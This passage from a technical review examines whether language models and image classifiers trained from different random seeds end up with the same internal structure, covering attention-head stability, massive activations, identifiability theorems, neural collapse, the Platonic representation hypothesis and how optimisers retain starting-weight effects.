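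Runs agreed closely on tokens that were almost certain from the context, but about equally poorly on all others, from mildly to very surprising. For example, the word ending "ptions", which is easy to predict after the first half of "descriptions", had a divergence of 0.01. A typical token had about 0.41, and the capitalised fragment "LEY" had 2.87.

Two language models can therefore seem more or less alike depending on the text used to test them. A test of everyday sentences would show closer agreement than one full of names and technical terms. Fehlauer and colleagues used only English, and their sample was small.

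### Runs that go wrong

These comparisons assume that every run trained successfully, but some runs don't. Van der Wal and colleagues compared their fifty runs on task performance, internal representations and how the weights developed, and judged language-model training to be largely stable, "with some exceptions".

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a much higher failure rate. Its eight language models differed only in initialisation and data order, and it describes their training recipe as ordinary. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely options. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

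Failed runs can distort a study of internal structure, because a broken model may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to how it solves the task. *Through the Looking Glass* separated out the failed runs by perplexity alone, before measuring anything inside the models. Removing runs because they look strange inside would make the runs seem more alike than they are.

Language models may keep traces of their seed even when training succeeds. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites research that found identifiable "fingerprints" of the seed in finished language models.

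### Matching attention heads

Researchers often describe a circuit in a language model by listing its attention heads and what each one does. Such a description applies to other training runs only if those runs have the same heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*.

They trained 26 configurations of transformer. Twenty-four of these combined 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without the non-attention parts of each layer, and with one of two optimisers. They trained each of these with 50 seeds. The other two were versions of GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They trained each of those with five seeds, for 1,210 runs in all.

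To decide whether a head in one run has a counterpart in another, they took four steps.

1. Give both runs the same prompt and write out each head's attention as a table, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the two heads' tables, which is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common. Average this over 100 prompts.
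3. Compare the head with every head in the same layer of the other run, and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the results.

For a head h in run m, the stability score is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ maxⱼ s(h, j)

where N is the number of runs, the sum covers the other runs, s is the average similarity from the second step, and j ranges over the heads in the matching layer.

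In one model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the output. Other configurations had a similar dip, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was near the middle. The dip was smaller in models trained with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

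A score of 0.70 could come from a mix of near-perfect and poor matches between heads, or from many moderate matches, so it doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. Bali and colleagues found layers of both kinds.

The score is also hard to judge without knowing how high unrelated heads would score. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token and another always to the first token. Their tables agree in the first two rows, because the first token can attend only to itself and the token before the second is the first, but differ in every other row. Their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is therefore 2/n, which is 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty.

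Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, which they attribute to tokens having more ways to interact. Some of the fall may be an arithmetic effect, since short prompts make even unrelated heads look alike.

The high scores in the first layers may have a similar explanation. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single run and found that those in the early and late layers resembled one another more than those in the middle layers did. If all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them is easy to match well in another run, whereas a distinct head needs a particular counterpart. The middle layers may therefore have low scores partly because they contain more kinds of head.

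The matching also lets several heads share one partner. If one run has four heads that attend to the previous token and another has only one, all four match that one well. The score can show that a type of head recurs, but not how many heads of that type each run has.

Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and measured how much perplexity rose. In the later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, the heads a researcher would most want to study in those layers are the least likely to appear in another run.

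### The running total

Each head adds its result to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Different heads can produce the same total. If two heads add 3 and 1 to one of these numbers in the first run, and 2 and 2 in the second, the total added is 4 in both.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable across seeds than the attention heads that feed into it. This would help explain how runs with different heads make similar predictions. But they compared heads using cosine similarity between their attention tables, and compared residual streams using CKA, which ignores rotations. The two scores are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them means little.

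High CKA may also come more from the architecture than from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 different language models on 800 problems and found that the average CKA between models was lower after training (0.61) than before it (0.86). The paper didn't compare different seeds of one model, but the same could be true of them.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) gives weaker support. It used CKA to compare the layers within each model, for three seeds, and found that the pattern of which layers resemble each other was very similar across seeds. Two runs could share such a pattern even if their layers held different information. The models also began language training with layers already trained on formal logic, so the runs may have had more in common at the start than ordinary runs do.

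### What would make two heads the same?

Bali and colleagues count two heads as alike if they attend to the same tokens. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that "the same circuit" can mean several things and proposes five ways parts of two models might correspond.

- Function: they do the same job.
- Development: they appear at the same stage of training.
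- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relations: they connect to other parts in the same way.
- Configuration: their weights occupy the same region of weight space.

Trott considers function the only property on the list that two circuits must share to count as the same. The others are extra evidence, and two circuits can match on some of them but not others. The list doesn't include a head's number within its layer because that number is arbitrary, like the order of units in a layer.

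Induction heads largely meet this standard. According to Trott's review of earlier work, they appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths, and they work with a head that attends to the previous token. That last similarity is partly true by definition, since researchers identify the circuit by its two parts. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language account of the same ideas, Trott adds that he knows of no study of whether induction heads also match in configuration.

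Other circuits also seem to form on a common schedule. Trott describes a study by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, that followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models, including one that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits developed similarly in models of different sizes. Trott cites this and other work as evidence that specialised circuits begin to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens. Comparing sizes is in one way a harder test than comparing seeds, because the architecture changes too, but it can't show how much models of the same size differ when trained from different seeds.

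### The same time but different layers

Trott made that comparison for one of the simplest parts a language model can have, a head that attends to the previous token. He calls it a 1-back head. He gave short stories to nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and scored each head by

R = 1/(n − 1) × Σ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

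Strong 1-back heads appeared at about step 1,000 in all four model sizes, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score across all models and checkpoints. Development curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and end high will be correlated to some extent, so the narrow range of starting times is better evidence than the correlations. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their strongest heads reached higher scores.

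Step 1,000 is in the middle of the phase when Fehlauer and colleagues found the predictions of Pythia models rapidly diverging. Models trained from different seeds were forming the same kind of head at the same time, but their predictions still became less alike. Developing the same component at the same time therefore isn't enough to make two models behave similarly, at least while the rest of the model is still developing.

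The timing may depend on the training setup. All Pythia models of a given size use the same learning-rate schedule, whatever their seed, which could make them form the same heads at about the same time. Models trained on a different schedule might form those heads earlier or later.

The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers, the strongest 1-back head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, Trott found little consistency except that the heads tended to be in the middle layers.

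Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for heads that help with ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word back to the word that settles its meaning. In about half of the nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the strongest such head was in layer 3, and in the rest it was in layer 4. In every seed, the largest change in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

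The two studies may have found the same heads. In the main Pythia-14M run, Rivière and Trott identified two candidate heads in layer 3, then put extra words between the clue and the ambiguous word, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One head still attended to "friendly", but the other, which had been stronger, attended to "of", as a 1-back head would. So the two studies' findings of a split between layers 3 and 4 aren't fully independent.

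Removing these two heads made the main run noticeably worse at separating the meanings of ambiguous words, which shows that they matter to the task in that run. For the other seeds, Rivière and Trott compared attention patterns and timing but didn't remove any heads. Trott's study of 1-back heads used only attention patterns. The evidence that heads do the same job across seeds therefore comes mainly from where they attend, and less from tests of what they do.

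Bali and colleagues' main test compares each attention head only with heads in the same layer of the other run, so a head whose counterpart is in a neighbouring layer would score poorly. When they allowed matches from any layer, scores rose only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from the same layer or one near it. Counterparts in different layers therefore explain only a small part of the instability they found.

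### Massive activations

Researchers can sometimes also see when a run settles on one of several equivalent options. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend to something. This is often the first token, which then acts as an "attention sink". At that token, a few of the numbers in the residual stream become hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These numbers are called massive activations, and each position in the residual stream is called a channel.

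McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared the three largest channels at the sink in different seeds.

| Model | Run | Three largest channels, in numerical order |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | First seed | 207, 308, 399 |
| 51 million parameters | Second seed | 114, 263, 399 |
| Pythia-410M | Main run | 130, 357, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | Seed 1 | 27, 110, 345 |
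| Pythia-410M | Seed 2 | 216, 424, 584 |

The three Pythia runs have no channels in common. We would expect this if any channel could take the role, because three random sets of three from about a thousand channels would share none roughly 97% of the time. The two smaller models share channel 399. With 512 channels, two random sets would overlap less than 2% of the time, but one shared channel isn't enough to show that some channels have an advantage.

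Channel numbers are arbitrary, like the order of units in a layer, so they reveal little about whether the runs work differently. CKA ignores them, so the residual stream can get a high similarity score even when massive activations occupy different channels in each seed. McClendon and colleagues also found differences that renumbering can't explain. The runs differed in the number of channels involved (one to three), the layer where the large values first appeared, and the token that served as the sink.

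Each run's largest channels are set early in training. In Pythia-410M, the three channels that were largest at the end had been the top three since about step 4,000 of 143,000, or 3% of training. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel changed from channel 221 to 308 to 207, then stayed the same from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

The chosen channels kept changing in size long after that. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels in Pythia-410M went from 55% to 99% of the sink token's total squared activity, as the other channels shrank. Removing one of the surviving channels at step 16,000 barely reduced attention to the sink, while removing all three reduced it much more, so the remaining channels can partly compensate when one is missing. McClendon and colleagues tested several explanations for why some large channels survive and others fade, but none worked.

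This resembles the competition between frequencies in clock addition, although there the starting weights helped to predict the winners.

### How large were the models?

These studies compare seeds only in models with up to 410 million parameters. McClendon and colleagues also examined larger Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but only one run of each size. Bali and colleagues' largest model has 124 million parameters, and Rivière and Trott compared seeds only at 14 million.

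Within this range, larger models trained from different seeds seem to make more similar predictions but have less similar internal parts. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions grew alike faster, while Bali and colleagues found that deeper models had less stable heads in their middle layers. Both trends could continue at larger sizes. A larger model has more heads that can perform the same function, so losing any one of them matters less. When Rivière and Trott removed heads from Pythia-410M, which has 384 of them, the effect was about a thirtieth of that in Pythia-14M. With that much overlap, models from different seeds could distribute functions among their heads in many ways and still make similar predictions.

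Extending either trend very far would be risky. Going from 14 million to 410 million parameters is about a 29-fold increase, and reaching 410 billion would take a further 1,000-fold increase. Bali and colleagues' deepest models also had only five seeds each and trained on more text than the others, from a different source, so depth wasn't the only difference.

Checking larger models would mean training each one several times, which is expensive. As Trott notes, most models have no publicly available version trained from a second seed, so a researcher who finds a circuit in one of them usually can't check whether it would appear with a different seed.

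## When does a task leave only one solution to find?

Retraining a large model to see whether a circuit comes back takes a lot of compute, but for some tasks mathematics can give part of the answer. If every optimal solution to a task has the same internal structure, any two runs that reach an optimum must share that structure, whatever their starting weights. Clock addition with a prime number doesn't have a single optimal structure, because relabelling the numbers turns a solution that uses one frequency into an equally good solution that uses another.

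No theorem can rule out reordering the units, and most fix the structure only up to some broader change of coordinates, such as a rotation of a layer's activity or any invertible linear change. Most also describe the optimal solutions without proving that training reaches one.

### Linear networks learn the strongest patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a linear network with one hidden layer learns. Its output is W₂W₁x, and gradient descent reduces its squared error in very small steps. They assume that the inputs are whitened, which means that all input directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. Everything the network can learn is then in one matrix, which holds the correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits that matrix into modes:

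Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links an input pattern v to an output pattern u with strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one birds from fish.

The exact solution needs special starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, so that the modes don't interfere with one another. Let a be a mode's weight into the hidden layer and b its weight out of it. Then

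τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Both weights stop changing when ab = s. If they start equal, with a small product u₀, the mode reaches half its final strength at time

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at 1.04τ and a mode of strength 1 at 3.45τ. At 1.04τ, the weaker mode has reached only 0.8% of its final strength. All runs of this kind learn the same modes in the same order.

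In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed these curves closely. A nonlinear network trained on the same task did too, though Saxe and colleagues expect this result to depend on the task.

The end of training is also predictable. Suppose the data have modes of strength 5, 3 and 1, but the network has only two hidden units. Training can come to rest when the network has learned any two of the modes, but only the resting point with the modes of strength 5 and 3 is stable. Unless the weakest mode learned and the strongest mode left out are equally strong, all runs that converge end up computing the same function.

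They can have different hidden layers. Rotating the hidden activity and undoing the rotation in the output weights changes neither the output nor the CKA. The balance between a and b can also differ between runs, and this does affect CKA. The starting weights set the balance, because a² − b² stays constant throughout training. For a mode of strength 4, a run that starts with a = b ends with both at 2, while a run that starts with a² − b² = −15 ends with a = 1 and b = 4. If a second mode of strength 1 is balanced in both runs, the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.86, although the two networks give identical outputs.

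Small starting weights remove most of this freedom, because a² − b² is then close to zero in every run. Simon and colleagues note that many nonlinear networks have similar constants, and that the noise in SGD makes them only approximately constant.

### How noise could settle the balance

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that SGD's noise can determine the balance between layers in a linear model. The model is a chain of trainable layers between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks, A and B, may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. Their inputs may also be different versions of the same data, Z_A x and Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible. This crudely represents one network trained on images and another trained on their captions. Both networks learn the same labels,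 which are a linear function of x plus random noise.

Ziyin and Chuang don't follow SGD step by step. They use an earlier approximation, in which SGD with learning rate η behaves as if it were minimising

E[ℓ] + η E[‖∇ℓ‖²]

where ℓ is the loss on one example and E is the average over examples. The second term favours weights at which single examples produce small gradients. As η shrinks towards zero, it acts as a tie-breaker among the solutions with the lowest loss. The proof then has four steps.

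1. As in Braun and colleagues' proof, an invertible change to one layer can cancel out in the next, so there are infinitely many lowest-loss solutions. In almost all of them the hidden layers of A and B don't match.
2. The same change does alter the gradients. Scaling one layer up by a factor e^λ, and the next down by the same factor, multiplies their squared gradients by e^(−2λ) and e^(2λ). The sum has a single lowest point, where the two are equal.
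3. Repeating this for other invertible changes gives an equation that links each layer to the next. Since the layers together must also compute the right function, each layer's activity is fixed up to rotation and overall scale.
4. The fixed matrices, Z_A, Z_B and the layer's position all drop out of the answer. Every layer of A therefore matches every layer of B, with a CKA of 1.

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have one hidden layer and must copy two uncorrelated inputs of equal size to their outputs, with equal noise in both labels. A receives the inputs unchanged, while B receives the first one magnified nine times. In the solution with the smallest gradients, the two inputs have equal size in the hidden layers of both networks. If weight decay selects the solution instead, A's hidden layer stays the same, but B's makes the first input three times as large as the second, and the CKA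 between the two layers falls to 0.78. Two runs of A would still match each other, so weight decay does less harm when runs differ only in their seed.

Ziyin and Chuang list other conditions that break the perfect match. Without noise, the match fails because the balance depends on the starting weights. It also fails if the networks' labels differ by a linear transformation, if one network gets stuck before it has learned every mode, or if each network receives features that the other doesn't.

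The theorem is also narrower than the paper's summary, which states that networks trained with SGD "will become" aligned. It assumes that both networks are already at a global minimum of the modified loss, and doesn't prove that SGD gets there. It also assumes that the network's remaining errors are unrelated to its inputs, which is unlikely for a language model that predicts common words better than rare ones. The middle layers of the solution only rotate their inputs, so they match partly because they change so little. Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA of real models at around 0.2, whereas the theorem gives 1.

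### Neural collapse

A more rigid structure appears in ordinary nonlinear classifiers, though only in one layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image classifier on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. Of the 480 models they trained, they studied the most accurate one for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. In the last layer before the output, four things happened together:

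- The activity for all the training images in a class shrank towards a single point, the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and equally far apart.
- The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest average.

With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle. Call them m₁, m₂ and m₃ and give each a length of 1. They add up to zero, because they are measured from the overall average and the classes are the same size. Therefore

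0 = ‖m₁ + m₂ + m₃‖² = 3 + 6 cos θ

where θ is the angle between any two of them. The cosine is −1/2, so the angle is 120 degrees. In coordinates, one such triangle is (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). With C classes the cosine is −1/(C − 1), which gives about 96 degrees for ten classes and almost exactly 90 for a thousand.

Two fully collapsed runs must have the same last layer up to rotation and scale. In both, the overlap between two training images is 1 if they share a class and −1/(C − 1) if they don't, where C is the number of classes, so the CKA is 1. But this arrangement depends only on the labels. A cat ends up as far from a dog as from a truck, and two networks could arrive at the same arrangement by recognising cats in different ways. Wang and colleagues had the same worry about layers near the output.

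Later theoretical work, which Simon and colleagues review, explains the geometry as the arrangement that minimizes cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls as the network puts more probability on the right label. Roughly, it pushes the classes apart while weight decay limits how far they can go, and an even spread then gives every class the most room. Weight decay helps produce this match but destroys the one in Ziyin and Chuang's model, which is a little awkward for a general theory.

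The argument also relies on the loss treating every class alike, which requires classes of equal size. Papyan and colleagues trimmed three of their datasets so that each dataset they used had equal numbers of images per class. With unequal classes, there is no obvious reason to expect equal angles.

Neural collapse also doesn't extend reliably to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on test images or on a new task. Papyan and colleagues, by contrast, had seen test performance improve as collapse progressed. Neural collapse is therefore compatible with Jordan's finding that equally accurate networks misclassify different test images.

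### Same predictions, linearly related representations

Identifiability theorems start from what a network predicts. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider any model that gives label y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the last layer's activity for input x, g(y) is a vector of output weights for label y, and the sum covers all the possible labels. This includes most classifiers, and also language models, whose labels are the possible next tokens. The theorem says that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and there are enough different labels, then one invertible matrix turns the first model's f(x) into the second's for every x.

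The proof is short. For any two labels, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. The sum in the denominator cancels from this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x)

where the primes mark the second model. If f(x) has M numbers, M suitable pairs of labels give M linear equations, which have a single solution for f′(x) in terms of f(x). The coefficients don't involve x, so the same matrix works for every input.

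Suppose two models each have two units and score three labels. The first model's output weights for the labels are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the second model's are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If the first model's activity is (2, 3), the labels score 2, 3 and 0. The second model produces the same scores only if its activity is (2, 1). For the models' scores to match on every input, the second model's activity must be (a, b − a) whenever the first model's is (a, b).

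With only two labels, there would be one equation for two unknowns, so part of the activity would be undetermined. In general, determining the activity of M units takes at least M + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with 768 units and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An ImageNet classifier may not meet it. ResNet50, for example, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer but only 1,000 classes to predict.

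Unlike a rotation, a linear change can lower the CKA between two models that make identical predictions. If the two units in the example are uncorrelated and vary equally in the first model, the CKA between the models is 0.80, while scores based on CCA would be 1. The theorem therefore gives some support, at least for this layer, to the older CCA-based scores that Kornblith and colleagues rejected.

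Roeder and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-unit representation, two networks with different random starting weights had almost perfectly linearly related representations after about 4,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks to match the top and bottom halves of images, and linear similarity rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. They compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layer was more similar across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. Circuits in earlier layers can differ in any way that leaves the final predictions unchanged.

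### Close predictions aren't enough

Two training runs never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Their representations can differ greatly even when the KL divergence between their predictions is tiny. Suppose there are two labels, and the gap between their scores for some input is 10 in one model and 20 in another. The right label gets a probability of 0.99995 in the first and almost exactly 1 in the second, so the divergence is about 0.00005. But the second model's activity in the direction that determines the gap is twice as large. If the models have equal gaps on a different input, no single linear map can fit both inputs. One of the proofs in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) relies on the same effect, that differences between two models' scores barely affect the divergence once both are nearly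 certain of the same label.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that some models' representations are nearly the same from run to run, to within a stated error. In some cases, they can differ beyond that error only by a rotation. The paper proves that independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently, can then remove the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the components undetermined. Its experiments suggest that this also works on existing pretrained models.

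### Recovering the factors behind the data

A stronger kind of theorem compares a network with whatever produced its data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, imagine that each image comes from a short list of hidden factors z, such as position, size and colour. They assume that

- z is a point on a sphere, and each class has a centre v_c on it, with enough classes spread widely enough
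- within a class, the probability of z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so points cluster around the centre, more tightly for larger κ
- different values of z always give different images.

They prove that a classifier at the global minimum of cross-entropy has a last layer, f(x), that is a linear function of z. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the true probability of class c given the image proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). A classifier at the minimum must output these probabilities, and its own formula has the same form, with f(x) in place of z. Comparing pairs of classes, as in Roeder and colleagues' proof, then gives linear equations that link f(x) to z. The last layers of any two runs that reach the minimum must therefore be linearly related to each other.

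It is surprising that labels alone could do this, because each label gives only an image's class. Reizinger and colleagues checked the result on simulated data by fitting a linear map from the last layer to z and measuring how much of the variation in z it explained.

| Simulated data | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| 5 factors, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| Same, with 20 factors | 82.1% |
| Same as the first, with κ = 50 | 65.5% |
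| Same as the first, with a normal distribution within classes | 99.6% |
| Same as the first, with a Laplace distribution within classes | 85.4% |

The second and third rows satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data but still fall well short of 100%, presumably because the sample was finite or training stopped before reaching the global minimum. Even a correct theorem about optimal solutions can therefore be a poor predictor of what a trained network contains. In the fourth row, violating an assumption did not lower the result.

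The support is weaker on more realistic images. For one set of rendered 3D shapes, the correlation between an object's true size and the best linear prediction of it rose from 0.21 using raw pixels to 0.99 using a network trained only to recognise categories. For photographs of a real robot arm, the correlation for vertical position rose from 0.44 to 0.71. On ImageNet, linear maps from two trained classifiers could predict most human-annotated properties better than chance, but some, such as brightness, could also be predicted from the raw images or from untrained networks. Reizinger and colleagues accept that the annotated properties probably aren't the true factors behind the images.

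### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes a much broader claim, based mainly on observation. It argues that as models grow larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even across different architectures, training data and kinds of input, and approach a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. It proposes three reasons for this: few representations serve many tasks at once, larger models are better able to find them, and training favours simple solutions.

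The main test takes captioned images and measures the neighbour overlap between a vision model's representations of the images and a language model's representations of the captions. Much of the later argument is about this measure.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for the inflated similarity scores that come with greater width or depth. They pair the inputs at random to measure how high a score can get by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence in measures of overall arrangement mostly disappears. Different models still place the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those neighbours differ. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

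Even that agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models drops as the set of test images grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the drop to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. An image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, which is a far stricter test. The two papers are largely compatible, since vision and language models could agree that a photograph of a dog belongs near other dogs and still disagree about which dogs are closest.

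*Back into Plato's Cave* also reports that among recent language models, greater ability no longer brings closer agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that it still does when the captions are clean and informative. Both findings could be right, because a vague caption fits many images and a better language model can't supply the missing details. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between ability and similarity appears only with the neighbour measure.

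The choice of measure matters in astronomy too. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy and Lutterbach, 2026) compared representations of matched observations from two sky surveys, using five families of models. Larger models agreed more clearly after a fitted linear map translated one representation into the other, and the maps were far from rotations. The identifiability theorems would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, in which larger models come closer to a linear relationship but not to the same geometry.

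*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that correlations alone can't establish what a representation is about. If cows in the data nearly always stand on grass, two models may agree because both track cows or because both track grass, so their agreement wouldn't show that either had found the underlying reality.

Most of this evidence comes from models that differ in many ways at once, so it is only indirect evidence about runs that differ only in their seed. Herbst and colleagues found that models trained on the same kind of data agree much more closely than vision models do with language models. Poor agreement between models trained on different kinds of data therefore doesn't give us a reason to expect the same between seeds.

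*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) suggests that the training objective may matter more than model size. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. The paper proves that a JEPA for images and a JEPA for text have the same solution up to a rotation, provided that both kinds of data depict the same world and that their paired views relate the same states of it. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next token. In the paper's tests, a text JEPA with 33 million parameters, trained on the text accompanying 50 million web images, matched vision models about as well as language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its score was only 0.125, far below the perfect match in the theorem.

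## What makes training forget its starting weights?

When many solutions fit the training data equally well, the starting weights can determine which one a run reaches. This can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2. The loss is then

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²/2

and any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly. The slope of the loss is w₁ + w₂ − 2 for both weights, so gradient descent moves them by the same amount and never changes the difference between them. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (3, 0) keeps its difference of 3 and ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both runs reach zero loss, but for the new input (1, 0), which uses only the first weight, one outputs 1 and the other 2.5.

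Weight decay can remove this trace of the start. It pulls each weight towards zero at a rate λ, so the difference shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With λ = 0.01, both runs end near (1, 1). The run from (3, 0) takes a long time to get there:

| Training time t | Weights | Loss on the example | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 0.5 | 3 |
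| 5 | (2.42, −0.43) | 0.00005 | 2.42 |
| 100 | (1.55, 0.44) | 0.00005 | 1.55 |
| 500 | (1.01, 0.98) | 0.00005 | 1.01 |

The run has fitted its example by t = 5, but the influence of its starting weights takes about a hundred times longer to fade. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the influence of a run's starting weights is gone.

Changing the optimiser wouldn't help here. Adam, which most language-model training uses in some form, divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The two weights always have equal gradients, so Adam also moves them equally and keeps the difference between them the same.

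### Initialisation memory

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues measured how strongly image classifiers depend on the scale of their starting weights. They drew the weights from a bell curve and set its width with a factor σ, where 1 is a common choice. They combined 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5 with five optimisers and five batch sizes, and trained each combination with ten seeds, making 6,250 networks in all. Each was a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with a low learning rate that fell from 0.001. They tested each network at the point in training where its loss on validation images was lowest.

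They define initialisation memory as

memory = max over σ of A(σ) − min over σ of A(σ)

where A(σ) is the average test accuracy of the ten seeds at that scale. If the scale makes no difference by the end of training, the memory is zero.

With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once. With batches of 16, the spread was 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, reduced SGD's spread to 10.9 points with batches of 16 but barely reduced it with batches of 128.

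The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the contrast between SGD and Adam. With batches of 128, after all 300 epochs, validation accuracy at the smallest and largest scales still differed by 24.4 points for SGD and 2.2 points for Adam.

Longer training didn't make SGD forget its starting weights either. Das and colleagues trained networks for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, and the spread hardly changed. This control used only one seed at each of five scales, but the effect is so large that seed noise is unlikely to explain it.

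Random flips and crops of the images also reduced SGD's spread, from 26.5 to 18.9 points with batches of 128 and from 22.8 to 8.3 with batches of 16. The spread was slightly smaller in deeper networks, at 24.2 points for ResNet-56 and 20.4 for ResNet-110, but only because these networks were less accurate at every scale of starting weights. With the largest starting weights, ResNet-56 fitted only 61% of its training images.

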